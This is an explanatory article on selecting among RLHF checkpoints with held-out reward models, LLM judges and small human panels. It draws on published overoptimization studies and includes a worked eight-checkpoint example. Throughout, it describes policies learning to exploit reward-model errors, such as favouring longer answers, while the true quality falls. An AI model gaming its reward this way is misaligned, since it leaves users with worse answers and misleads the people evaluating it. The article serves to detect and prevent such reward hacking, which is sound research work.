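# Choosing among RLHF checkpoints with held-out reward models, LLM judges and small human evaluations

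## What is being chosen, and why the training reward cannot choose it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. First, developers start with a language model that already follows instructions. Second, they collect preference pairs (a prompt, two responses and a rater's judgment of which is better) and train a second model, the reward model, to give a higher score to the response that people prefer. Third, they repeatedly have the language model answer a batch of prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the language model's weights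 so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The language model being trained is called the policy, and the score the algorithm optimizes is the training reward. Engineers periodically save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and at the end of the run they have to choose one to keep. They want the one with the highest gold quality, meaning the quality they actually care about. They can't measure gold quality directly, but they do have the training reward.

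*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies the same choice in ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. It calls the choice a "finite-information decision problem", in which a rule must pick one checkpoint from limited validation data after the run is over. In reinforcement learning, people commonly go by the aggregated reward or a held-out validation set, and either can mislead, according to *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025). *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) finds that most papers in a neighbouring field, where a program can check the answers, don't state their selection rule. Taking checkpoints at their peak instead of at a fixed point in training raised benchmark scores there by nearly two points.

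### From a difference in reward to a win probability

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the last token into a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s. If response A has reward r(A) and response B has reward r(B), the model puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

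P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Training adjusts the reward model so that this formula assigns a high probability to the choices the raters made. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and reward differences of 0.5, 1 and 2 give 62%, 73% and 88% respectively. The formula also converts a win rate p into a reward difference of log(p/(1 − p)), so a checkpoint that wins 60% of its comparisons is ahead by about 0.4 in reward.

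A reward model's predicted probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 100 to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so a reward of 3.2 can't be interpreted without knowing what other responses scored.

The formula also allows for a lot of noise. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) scored 300,000 pairs of responses with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and drew preference labels at random using the formula's probabilities. The label favoured the lower-scoring response in 33.6% of pairs. The conversion also assumes that the rewards are on the right scale. The paper's general version of the formula divides the difference by a noise parameter, so a difference of 1 on a rescaled reward need not mean a 73% chance of being preferred.

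### How gold quality rises and then falls

Tracking how the training reward drifts away from gold quality requires measuring gold quality at many points in training, which is expensive with human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response it scored higher in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The policy never had access to the gold score, just as a real policy has no access to what people would say on reflection.

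Gao and colleagues put KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) on the horizontal axis of their plots. It measures, in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from where training started. It is the average, over responses the current policy writes, of the log ratio of each response's probability now to its probability at the start. They work with the square root of KL distance, d. Without an explicit penalty on drift, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

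In every such run the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The stretch after the peak is overoptimization. Later work with rubric-based rewards found the same shape. For reinforcement learning, this curve fits the gold score:

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. To find the peak, differentiate:

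R′(d) = α − β log d − β.

This is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

d* = exp(α/β − 1),

and putting d* back into the curve gives a peak height of β·d*. The second derivative is −β/d, which is negative everywhere, so there is one peak and no second rise. Near d = 0 the form breaks down, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues point this out themselves, and kept the form because the alternatives with a finite slope fitted or extrapolated worse.

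This formula probably can't tell us when to stop training without scoring the checkpoints. Fitting α and β takes gold scores, and someone who has gold scores for all the checkpoints can simply take the highest. Gao and colleagues had some success extrapolating from early points to later ones, but a small error in the fit can move the predicted peak a long way. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves d* from 4.5 to 6.4, which about doubles the KL distance at the peak, from 20 nats to 41.

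Reusing the peak from an earlier run is no safer. Gao and colleagues found that as the reward model grew, α hardly changed while β shrank smoothly, so a bigger reward model pushes the peak later and higher. More preference data also gave better gold scores, though below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Retraining the reward model on fresh data during the run shifts the peak too. On their simplifying assumptions, spreading the same distance over k rounds adds β·d·log k to the gold score, which puts the new peak at k times the old d*. KL distances also don't carry over between optimization methods. Best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one, follows a different curve, d(α − βd), and uses far less KL for the same improvement. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, however, peaked at almost the same KL distance.

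In these experiments, a penalty on KL distance, the usual safeguard during training, worked like stopping early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved and hardly at all on the size of the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

Noise in the reward model would not by itself make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Among responses with a given proxy score, the expected true reward then rises by Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) for each unit of proxy score. If the noise has the same variance as the reward, half of any gain in proxy score is, on average, a gain in true reward. The gold score never falls under such noise, and the checkpoint with the highest training reward would still be the best one. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the policy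 leaving the region in which the reward model was trained. For instance, longer answers may always have been better among the training examples, and the reward model then keeps giving higher scores for length well past the point where length helps.

A riddle from Gao and colleagues' experiments illustrates this: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They sampled increasing numbers of answers and used a 12-million-parameter proxy to choose the best. Out of ten, it chose "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it chose a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it chose one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold score fluctuates on a single prompt, and the clean curve appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also makes errors, as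 its high score for the pothole answer suggests. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limit of their set-up, which measures the gap between a proxy and its labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. They add that their reward models may be more closely correlated with one another than a real reward model is with real people.

Aouad and colleagues re-examine the effect of the amount of preference data, which the 2022 work left unclear. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain in gold reward cannot exceed a constant times √min(K, log M), where K is the policy's KL budget and M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model. (The exact bound scales M by the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.) Beyond K ≈ log M, more optimization brings no further gain. The KL budget should therefore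 grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, roughly doubles log M.

The experiments tested this with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on labels from the 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best gold gain followed √log M closely, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, but for the smallest proxy a plain log M fit equally well, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than those values suggest. Two other limitations matter more for choosing a checkpoint. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train any policy with reinforcement learning. The bound also levels off where the 2022 curve turns down, so it describes how much gain the data can support but not how much a run loses by going too far. The safe distance depends on the data behind the reward model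 through constants that aren't known in advance, so it has to be measured.

### An example with eight checkpoints

The following artificial example uses the fitted curve with α = 1 and β = 0.4 and assumes eight saved checkpoints, at d = 1, 2, …, 8. The training reward rises from each checkpoint to the next. Selection regret is the gold quality of the best checkpoint minus that of the chosen one. The last column converts this regret into a win rate with the Bradley–Terry formula, assuming gold quality is on the right scale for it.

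| Checkpoint (= d) | KL distance (nats) | Gold quality | Selection regret | Win rate of checkpoint 4 against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 69% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 0.33 | 58% |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 | 0.10 | 52% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.78 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 25 | 1.78 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 6 | 36 | 1.70 | 0.08 | 52% |
| 7 | 49 | 1.55 | 0.23 | 56% |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 | 0.43 | 61% |

The curve peaks at d* = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48, between the fourth and fifth checkpoints. Checkpoint 4 is ahead of checkpoint 5 by less than 0.001, which no rater would notice. An engineer who goes by the training reward picks checkpoint 8, which has a regret of 0.43, though people comparing its answers with checkpoint 4's would still prefer checkpoint 8's about four times in ten.

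The true win rates would be a little closer to 50% than the table shows, because the formula applies to a particular pair of responses, and rewards vary among responses from the same checkpoint. If those rewards have a standard deviation of 1 around the checkpoint's average, the 61% in the last row drops to about 58%.

Checkpoints 3 to 6 are all within 0.10 of the best, so half the checkpoints in the row are good choices and distinguishing 4 from 5 isn't worth the effort. A selection method needs to avoid the far end of the curve, which is where choosing by training reward leads.

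### Overfitting and overoptimization

The standard remedy for a misleading training score in machine learning is to compute the same score on fresh data. This exposes only one of the two failures that Lambert distinguishes. In overfitting, the model has learned its training examples too closely, so its score improves on them but gets worse on new examples. In overoptimization, the model gets better at earning the reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but the reward has stopped tracking what people want. Detecting overoptimization therefore requires a different scorer.

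Gao and colleagues remark that one can treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law (when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure), with the score on a finite sample as the measure. Someone choosing among eight checkpoints still needs to test for overfitting separately from other forms of Goodhart's law.

The selection rule in *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference well. *PRAGREST* trains language models to pick up implied meaning, such as the indirect request in a remark about a creased shirt. The training reward comes mostly from an LLM judge, an untuned copy of the starting model prompted to grade each answer against a reference answer. An answer counts as correct if the judge's probability of "yes" exceeds its probability of "no" by more than 0.8.

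They save a checkpoint at every optimizer step. To choose among them, they generate a new set of questions, 100 for each of six kinds of implied meaning, and throw out any question that also appears in the training data. Every checkpoint answers the same questions once, with no randomness in the sampling. The same judge marks the answers at the same threshold, and the checkpoint with the highest accuracy wins. Ties go to the later step. Park and colleagues are candid about what this measures: selection accuracy is "the GRPO training reward itself, computed on held-out data", GRPO being their reinforcement learning algorithm. (Strictly it is the correctness part of the reward, without the smaller part for formatting.)

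A checkpoint that had memorized its training questions would do badly on the new ones. The rule also prevents anyone from picking a flattering checkpoint by hand, and nothing leaks from the four public benchmarks on which Park and colleagues report their results. But it doesn't protect against the judge's mistakes. When Park and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 100 answers, the two agreed on 80, and about 22% of the answers the judge passed had been marked wrong or unclear by the humans. If training drifts toward such answers, measured accuracy rises on the new questions too, and the rule favours the checkpoint that has drifted furthest. The tie-break adds to this bias by picking the later step. Where overoptimization is the worry, the earlier step is the more conservative choice, although Park and colleagues describe the later one that way because it has absorbed more of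 the training signal. In the example above, their rule would choose checkpoint 8.

None of this shows that their models suffered from it. A reference answer leaves less room for gaming than an open-ended preference score, and on one benchmark GPT-4.1, a different judge, preferred the trained 14-billion-parameter model to the same model before reinforcement learning in 54% of decided comparisons. But this compares the trained model only with the start of the run. In the example, checkpoint 8 also beats its starting policy, by 1.35, but trails checkpoint 4 by 0.43. Determining whether an earlier checkpoint would have been better requires scoring every checkpoint with a second scorer.

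### What a held-out scorer has to get right

A held-out scorer is any scorer whose results are never used to update the policy. If they were, the scorer would become another training reward, and the policy would learn to exploit its weaknesses.

To choose a checkpoint, such a scorer only needs to rank the checkpoints correctly. A scorer that rates every checkpoint 5 points too high, or shrinks all the differences to a tenth of their size, still selects checkpoint 4, although smaller differences are harder to detect through noise. Ranking mistakes matter in proportion to their regret, so swapping checkpoints 4 and 5 is harmless, but swapping 4 and 8 is not.

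An error that grows during training can make a scorer select the wrong checkpoint. Suppose a scorer adds 0.1·d to the gold quality of each checkpoint, perhaps because answers get longer during training and it scores longer answers slightly higher. It would rate checkpoint 4 at 2.18 and checkpoint 6 at 2.30, and would select checkpoint 6 with a regret of 0.08. If it added 0.2·d instead, it would select checkpoint 7 with a regret of 0.23. The selected checkpoints are overrated by 0.6 and 1.4 respectively, but a constant error of either size across all checkpoints would have caused no regret.

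Three kinds of scorer are commonly used to evaluate checkpoints. A held-out reward model is trained separately from the one that supplies the training reward, for example on the other half of the preference data, and is used only for evaluation. An LLM judge is usually a stronger language model than the policy, prompted to grade a response or choose between two. A human panel is a small group of raters who compare responses from different checkpoints without knowing which checkpoint produced each response.

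## Scoring checkpoints with a held-out reward model

A held-out reward model is the easiest of these scorers to set up, because a team that has trained one reward model already has the data and code to train another. The team trains the policy against the first model, uses the second to score answers from every checkpoint, and picks the checkpoint with the highest average score. If the policy learns to exploit an error in the first model that the second doesn't share, the second model's scores will level off or fall while the training reward keeps rising.

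A held-out reward model helps choose a checkpoint only if it makes different mistakes from the training reward model. An exact copy of the training reward model would select the last checkpoint, just as the training reward model does.

### What to make different

| What differs between the two models | Mistakes this can expose | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Those caused by mislabelled pairs and chance patterns in one part of the data | Less training data for each model |
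| Prompts | Those tied to particular questions | Less training data for each model |
| Annotators | Those caused by the habits of individual raters | Less training data, and a record of who labelled what |
| Fine-tuning seed | Those caused by the random starting point and the order of the data | One more fine-tuning run |
| Pretraining seed | Those caused by chance during pretraining | A second pretraining run |
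| Base model | Those caused by one model's pretraining data and design | A second pretrained model |
| Size | Those caused by a small model's limited capacity | More computation for scoring |

Splitting the comparisons, prompts or annotators costs training data, and there is a rough formula for the price. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models of many sizes at Anthropic, an AI developer. They measured accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. On their helpfulness data it was roughly

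accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015·log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. Taking the logarithms as natural ones, a 52-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 comparisons would reach 71.9%. With half the data it would reach 70.8%. Cutting the model to 13 million parameters would cost about six points, so it's better to economize on comparisons than on size. The formula is only a guide, because the curves looked quite different when Bai and colleagues trained on a dataset of summaries.

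The loss to the policy is probably small too. If the best attainable gold gain follows the √log M curve that Aouad and colleagues fitted, halving a set of 100,000 comparisons lowers it by about 3%. But halving a set of 3,000 would leave each model with fewer than the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to beat chance clearly.

The split doesn't have to be equal. If the held-out model gets 10% of 100,000 comparisons, the formula puts it at 68.4%, and the training reward loses only 0.2 points. This split looks good for choosing checkpoints, for reasons given below, but nobody seems to have tested how small the held-out share can be.

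A random split of individual comparisons can put the same text in both parts. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers chose between two responses at every turn of a conversation, so consecutive comparisons share most of their text. Each conversation should therefore go entirely into one part. Splitting by annotator or annotation company is stricter still. Meta's *Llama 2* report (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) noted that different annotation vendors could lead to markedly different model performance. That finding concerned example answers, but preference labels may well vary in the same way.

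A team with little data can train both reward models on all of it and change only the fine-tuning seed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models on identical data, because models trained on less data did worse. Each model had a different random starting point for its scoring layer and saw the data in a different order. They used the models for a different purpose, optimizing a policy against the five models' average score, their lowest score, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement.

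Coste and colleagues' results give some idea of how much a change of seed helps. They trained five reward models on preference labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model, with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, optimizing the average score led to overoptimization, but optimizing the lowest score or the penalized average did not, so at least one of the five usually gave a low score to an answer that exploited the others. With PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, these two methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could evidently still find answers that all five models overrated, and a held-out model that differs only in its seed would overrate those answers as well.

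Changing the base model should do more, since most of a reward model's language ability comes from pretraining. A team that can't afford a second pretraining run can start from another organization's open model. It can also combine the options by training two different base models on separate halves of the comparisons.

### Scoring the samples

The evaluation prompts should be new to the policy and to both reward models, and every checkpoint should answer the same ones with the same sampling settings and length limit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used 2,000 unseen instructions and scored the policy every 300 steps of a 6,000-step run, which gives a curve with 20 points.

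Scoring takes little compute. Coste and colleagues used about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12.5 million answers with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, or nearly 18,000 answers per GPU hour. At that rate, eight checkpoints answering 2,000 prompts each would take about one GPU hour. A larger policy would take longer, mostly because generating the answers would be slower.

The raw averages of two reward models aren't comparable, because Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores. Bai and colleagues correct for this with mean removal, which subtracts each reward model's average score on a held-out reference set of several thousand samples from everything that model scores. Suppose the training reward model averages 1.2 on the reference set and the held-out model averages −0.7. If they give a checkpoint 3.0 and 1.1, both place it 1.8 above the reference average, and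 the gap of 1.9 between the raw scores comes entirely from the models' different reference averages.

The reference set has to stay the same throughout. Bai and colleagues say that unrelated plots in their paper may use different reference sets, so readers can't compare levels between them. Answers from the starting policy make a convenient reference because both curves then begin at zero.

Subtracting the mean corrects the zero point of a reward model's scores but not their scale. A reward model trained on noisier labels will usually spread its scores less, so a difference of 1 in its scores may reflect a larger gap in quality than the same difference from another model. Wolf and colleagues standardize scores before comparing two reward models, so two models that would rank policies identically count as equal. A simple way to correct the scale is to divide each model's scores by their standard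 deviation on the reference set. Another is to fit a multiplier for each model on a few hundred pairs with human labels, choosing the value at which the Bradley–Terry formula best predicts the labels.

With only one held-out model, normalizing its scores doesn't change the ranking of the checkpoints. Normalization matters when comparing the held-out curve with the training reward or combining scores from several held-out models.

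Averaging the held-out models' scores has the weakness that Coste and colleagues found in training. Suppose three held-out models score one checkpoint 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another 1.4, 2.0 and 3.2. The average favours the second checkpoint, 2.2 to 2.0. The lowest score favours the first, and so does the average minus half the variance, 2.0 to 1.9. The first checkpoint is the safer choice because the other two models don't support the 3.2, which may reflect an exploited mistake.

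An average over all prompts can also hide that a checkpoint is good at one thing and bad at another. An early version of Bai and colleagues' policy kept giving the same exaggerated responses to sensitive questions, such as telling anyone who expressed displeasure to seek therapy. When they scored helpfulness and harmlessness prompts separately, the policy's harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the scores in the preference data, while its helpfulness scores were in the normal range. They concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and probably under-optimized for helpfulness. The same comparison is useful for a held-out model. If a checkpoint's answers score higher than almost anything in the data that trained the held-out model, that model is extrapolating and its scores are less trustworthy.

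### The split-half experiment

Bai and colleagues tested the basic design in 2022. They split their comparison data in half and trained reward models, which they called preference models (PMs), on each half in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They then trained policies of the same seven sizes against the "train PMs" from one half and scored them throughout training with all seven "test PMs" from the other. In one experiment, the 52-billion-parameter train PM supplied the reward for every policy. In the other, each policy learned from the train PM of its own size. Each experiment therefore produced 49 pairings of policy and test PM.

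In all cases the train and test PM scores agreed closely at first, but later the test PM gave lower scores. In the runs that Bai and colleagues highlight, the scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. They interpret the gap as a sign that the policy had over-optimized the train PM, which had become overconfident in the policy's answers.

Bai and colleagues conclude that large reward models are better at telling policies apart. When they plotted test scores against policy size at 200,000 training samples, the slope was steeper for larger test PMs. Some of the steepness could come from larger models using a wider range of scores, which subtracting the mean doesn't correct. But policies trained against small reward models also eventually scored badly on the 52-billion-parameter one, which supports the same conclusion. Where there is a choice, the larger model should probably be the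 held-out one, although a small reward model is also easier for the policy to exploit during training.

Two details limit what we can conclude from the experiment. Bai and colleagues capped responses at 32 tokens, about two sentences, compared with 128 in their other runs. A policy can't gain much from padding its answers at that length, so one of the most common ways to exploit a reward model was largely unavailable. They also warn that the experiments "are not conclusive since the train and test PMs may exhibit correlated robustness failures". Both sets of models learned from the same pool of crowdworkers and shared a pretraining process. A random split of the data exposes errors specific to one sample of comparisons, but if crowdworkers in general favour confident answers, both sets of models learn that preference.

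Even a small overlap in mistakes can ruin the choice. Bai and colleagues found that the training score rose roughly in proportion to d, the square root of KL distance, for much of training. So take the example with eight checkpoints from the previous section and let the training reward equal d. Its error is then 0.4·d·log d. A held-out model that shares a fraction s of this error gives each checkpoint a score of

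d(1 − 0.4(1 − s)·log d),

which peaks at d = exp(1/(0.4(1 − s)) − 1). With no shared error the peak is at 4.5, as before. A model that shares 10% of the error selects checkpoint 6, with a regret of 0.08. At 15% it selects checkpoint 7, with a regret of 0.23. At 20% it selects checkpoint 8, and the held-out model has achieved nothing. These numbers come from one convenient curve, and a gold score that fell more steeply would be more forgiving.

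Stopping where the two curves separate would also be a mistake. In the same example, the training reward is already 0.55 above the gold quality at checkpoint 2, but quality keeps rising until checkpoint 4. Stopping at checkpoint 2 loses about a third of a point of gold quality, compared with 0.43 for continuing to the end. The separation only means that the training reward has started to overstate the gains. The checkpoint to look for is the one with the highest held-out score.

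Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, ran a similar two-model test on two other public datasets. HH-RLHF contains machine-written answers ranked by people, and SHP contains answers written by people. Their reward models are unusual in that GPT-4 rates each response from 1 to 10 on a list of features, and a linear regression turns the ratings into a score. For each dataset, they trained two such models, A and B, on separate subsets of equal size. A small language model then wrote N answers to each prompt, model A picked the best, and both models scored it. The researchers expected A's score to exceed B's by a wider margin as N grew, and took a small gap as a sign of robustness.

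On SHP, the models that used only five features had the smallest gap. Bravansky and colleagues suggest that the SHP comparisons are so noisy that models with more features fit the noise. But the five-feature models were also the least accurate, at 61.9% compared with 67.9% for the fifty-feature models. A small gap can mean that both models have learned the right thing or that both are too crude to differ. The test used best-of-n sampling rather than trained checkpoints, so it provides little evidence about how the gap develops during reinforcement learning.

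### How Meta chose among versions of Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues trained five successive versions of their chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, and had several variants to choose from at each stage. To save money and time, they first chose by the scores of their latest reward models, and later had people evaluate the major versions. Within a run, they stopped PPO training early based on evaluations on held-out prompts.

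The Llama 2 team took three precautions against the reward models misleading them. First, they had three annotators rate answers to a set of test prompts on a seven-point scale, and found that the average rating rose with the reward. Second, because a measure can diverge from human preferences once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law), they also scored the models with a more general reward model trained on a range of open-source preference datasets. They report that they had "not yet observed any such divergence". Third, they used both each new model and its predecessor to generate answers for the next round of annotation, so they could compare the two without collecting extra human judgments.

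The second check is the closest published example of a held-out reward model in routine use, but it's weaker than it looks. The reward models used in training had also learned partly from open-source preference data, so they shared some data with the held-out model. Models trained on open data may also have judged Llama's answers poorly. Touvron and colleagues tested two public reward models on pairs of responses from their own helpfulness annotation. The two models agreed with the annotators 52.8% and 53.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The team's own helpfulness model agreed 63.2% of the time. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of the general model used for the check. If it was about as accurate as the public models, the check would have needed a large sample to detect a moderate decline.

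Their own model's accuracy also depended heavily on how much the two responses differed in quality. It agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where one response was "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of pairs where the difference was negligible. This is tolerable for choosing a checkpoint, since mistakes between nearly equal responses matter little.

The human evaluation used about 4,000 prompts with three raters each. The largest Llama 2 chat model beat ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and tied on 31.5%, so it won about 53% of the comparisons that weren't ties. GPT-4, judging a different and smaller set of prompts, gave the latest model a win rate above 60%. Touvron and colleagues found an even larger lead with their own reward models, but warn that these may be biased in its favour. Such a bias needn't have affected their choice among versions if it was about the same for each. Raters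 agreed less when the two models were close, which is when a team most needs their judgments.

The models were improving overall, but RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing lines that rhyme, which the reward scores did not show. Touvron and colleagues found this by reading the answers. To fix it, they trained later versions on the best samples from all earlier rounds, not only the latest one.

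### Whether fresh reward models make selection unnecessary

Touvron and colleagues suggest a reason for the lack of divergence. They collected new human preferences every week on answers from the latest models and retrained the reward models on them, so the reward models never fell far behind the policy. If this were enough to prevent overoptimization, a held-out scorer would be less necessary.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea in simulation, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model standing in for the human raters. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions and the gold model labeled pairs of answers. They then trained a new reward model on the labels and a 410-million-parameter policy against that reward model. Refreshing the reward model helped. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, but by the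 fourth round it stayed positive at that distance. Training the reward model on the data from all rounds so far worked better than using only the newest data.

Overoptimization decreased, but gains tailed off after three rounds and some overoptimization remained after four, whatever the design. Within each round, the mismatch between the reward model's scores and the gold scores also grew again once the policy had moved far enough, so the best checkpoint still came before the last. The models were tiny and the simulated rater was always consistent, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a model like Llama 2. But the study gives no reason to think that regular refreshing makes it safe to keep the final checkpoint.

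Choosing a bad checkpoint can also harm later rounds of training. Wolf and colleagues found that a poor result in one round didn't carry over to the next when they started every round from the original policy. When they instead continued from the previous round's policy, an overoptimized policy couldn't recover, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A team that continues from its previous policy should therefore choose checkpoints more carefully than one that restarts from the original each round.

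When a team repeats RLHF in rounds, the reward model trained for round two can act as a held-out scorer for round one's checkpoints, because it has seen preferences on answers from round one's policy and never supplied the reward in round one. It arrives after the team has picked a policy to collect data with, but the team can avoid this problem by collecting data with several checkpoints at once. Bai and colleagues did something similar, deploying several snapshots together partly to keep the data diverse and partly to compare them. They found that people's ratings of the snapshots didn't match what the reward models predicted.

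Fresh data from late checkpoints is harder to score because most of the answers are good, and it's difficult to tell a good answer from a slightly better one. The final reward model that Bai and colleagues trained was right on 74% of pairs from their earliest models, 70% from an intermediate set, and 67% from the models trained with repeated feedback.

### Which reward models rank checkpoints well

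The evidence suggests that accuracy may be the wrong criterion for choosing a held-out reward model, even though it is the figure usually reported.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested reward models on 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers. The answers came from 20 language models. They calculated each reward model's accuracy on single pairs and also had it rank the 20 language models. They compared this ranking with the one from the human votes using the Spearman correlation, where 100 means an identical order. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model, separately with nine of the reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results.

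Accuracy on single pairs best predicted the quality of the trained model, while the Spearman correlation had almost no relation to that quality. The table gives some of the reward models' results on the harder prompts, with the Arena score (a rating based on the human votes) of the model each one trained. Without any further training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an Arena score of 1178.

| Reward model | Accuracy on single pairs (%) | Spearman correlation over 20 models | Arena score of the model it trained |
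|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 93.2 | 1216 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 76.1 | 1204 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8 | 33.5 | – |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 69.0 | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 95.5 | 1173 |

The Skywork model was right about individual pairs less often than NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, simply prefers longer answers. Yet Skywork ranked the 20 language models almost perfectly, while NaiveVerbosityModel ranked them very badly, probably because random mistakes cancel out over thousands of pairs and consistent ones don't. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a post on the benchmark by Frick, Li and colleagues, suggests that accuracy may be better for tasks that rank individual responses, such as training, and Spearman correlation for tasks that rank models, such as evaluation.

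Choosing a checkpoint means ranking models, so the Spearman correlation should be the better guide. On these figures, the Skywork model would be a poor training reward, since the model it trained ended up no better than the untrained one, but it could be a good held-out scorer. A small held-out share of the data may also be enough for ranking, because less data probably mainly makes the scores noisier, and averaging over many prompts reduces noise.

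The 20 language models came from many developers and differed widely, whereas checkpoints from one run are much more alike and have all trained against a close relative of the scorer. A reward model that ranks unrelated models well could therefore still fail on late checkpoints, where the policy has had thousands of steps to learn to exploit reward-model errors. The experiment also covered only nine reward models and one training method, DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers and so gives the policy less chance to exploit the reward model than PPO does. It measured how well a reward model trains a language model, not how well it picks checkpoints.

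The results from Bravansky and colleagues are another reason not to rely on accuracy. On the SHP data, their most accurate model used fifty features, and the answers it picked beat a random alternative 55% of the time, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Their five-feature model was six points less accurate, but the answers it picked won 65% of the time.

The best test of a held-out reward model would be a past run of the same kind. If a team has human comparisons between that run's checkpoints, it can check which checkpoint each candidate scorer would have chosen and compare the scorers' regret, the gap in human preference between the chosen checkpoint and the best one. Even four or five checkpoints from one run would reveal a scorer that always ranks the last one highest. Without such comparisons, the team can test each scorer's accuracy on pairs of answers, one from an early checkpoint and one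 from a late one.

### An experiment that would measure selection regret

No published experiment seems to have used a held-out reward model to choose a checkpoint and a gold model to score that choice. Bai and colleagues compared two reward models without gold scores for those runs, while Wolf and colleagues recorded gold scores throughout training but had no second reward model. An experiment combining the two designs would be fairly cheap and could use only open models.

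The gold model would be the 7-billion-parameter model that Coste and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues both used. It would label about 46,000 pairs of answers, and a quarter of the labels would then be flipped at random. The policy would need to train long enough to overoptimize, and Wolf and colleagues' 6,000 PPO steps with a very small KL penalty should be enough, since the gold score collapsed in their first round. Saving a checkpoint every 300 steps would give 20 to choose from.

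The experiment would then compare several ways of spending the same 46,000 comparisons:

- all of them for the training reward, keeping the last checkpoint;
- all of them for both models, with only the seed different;
- half for each model;
- 90% for the training reward and 10% for the held-out model;
- half for each, with a different base model for the held-out one.

For each arrangement, the held-out model would score the checkpoints on 1,000 unseen instructions and select one. The gold model would grade all the checkpoints on another 1,000, so a checkpoint wouldn't get credit for doing well on the first set by luck. Running each arrangement with eight random seeds, the number Wolf and colleagues used for most of their results, would show its average performance and how often it goes badly wrong.

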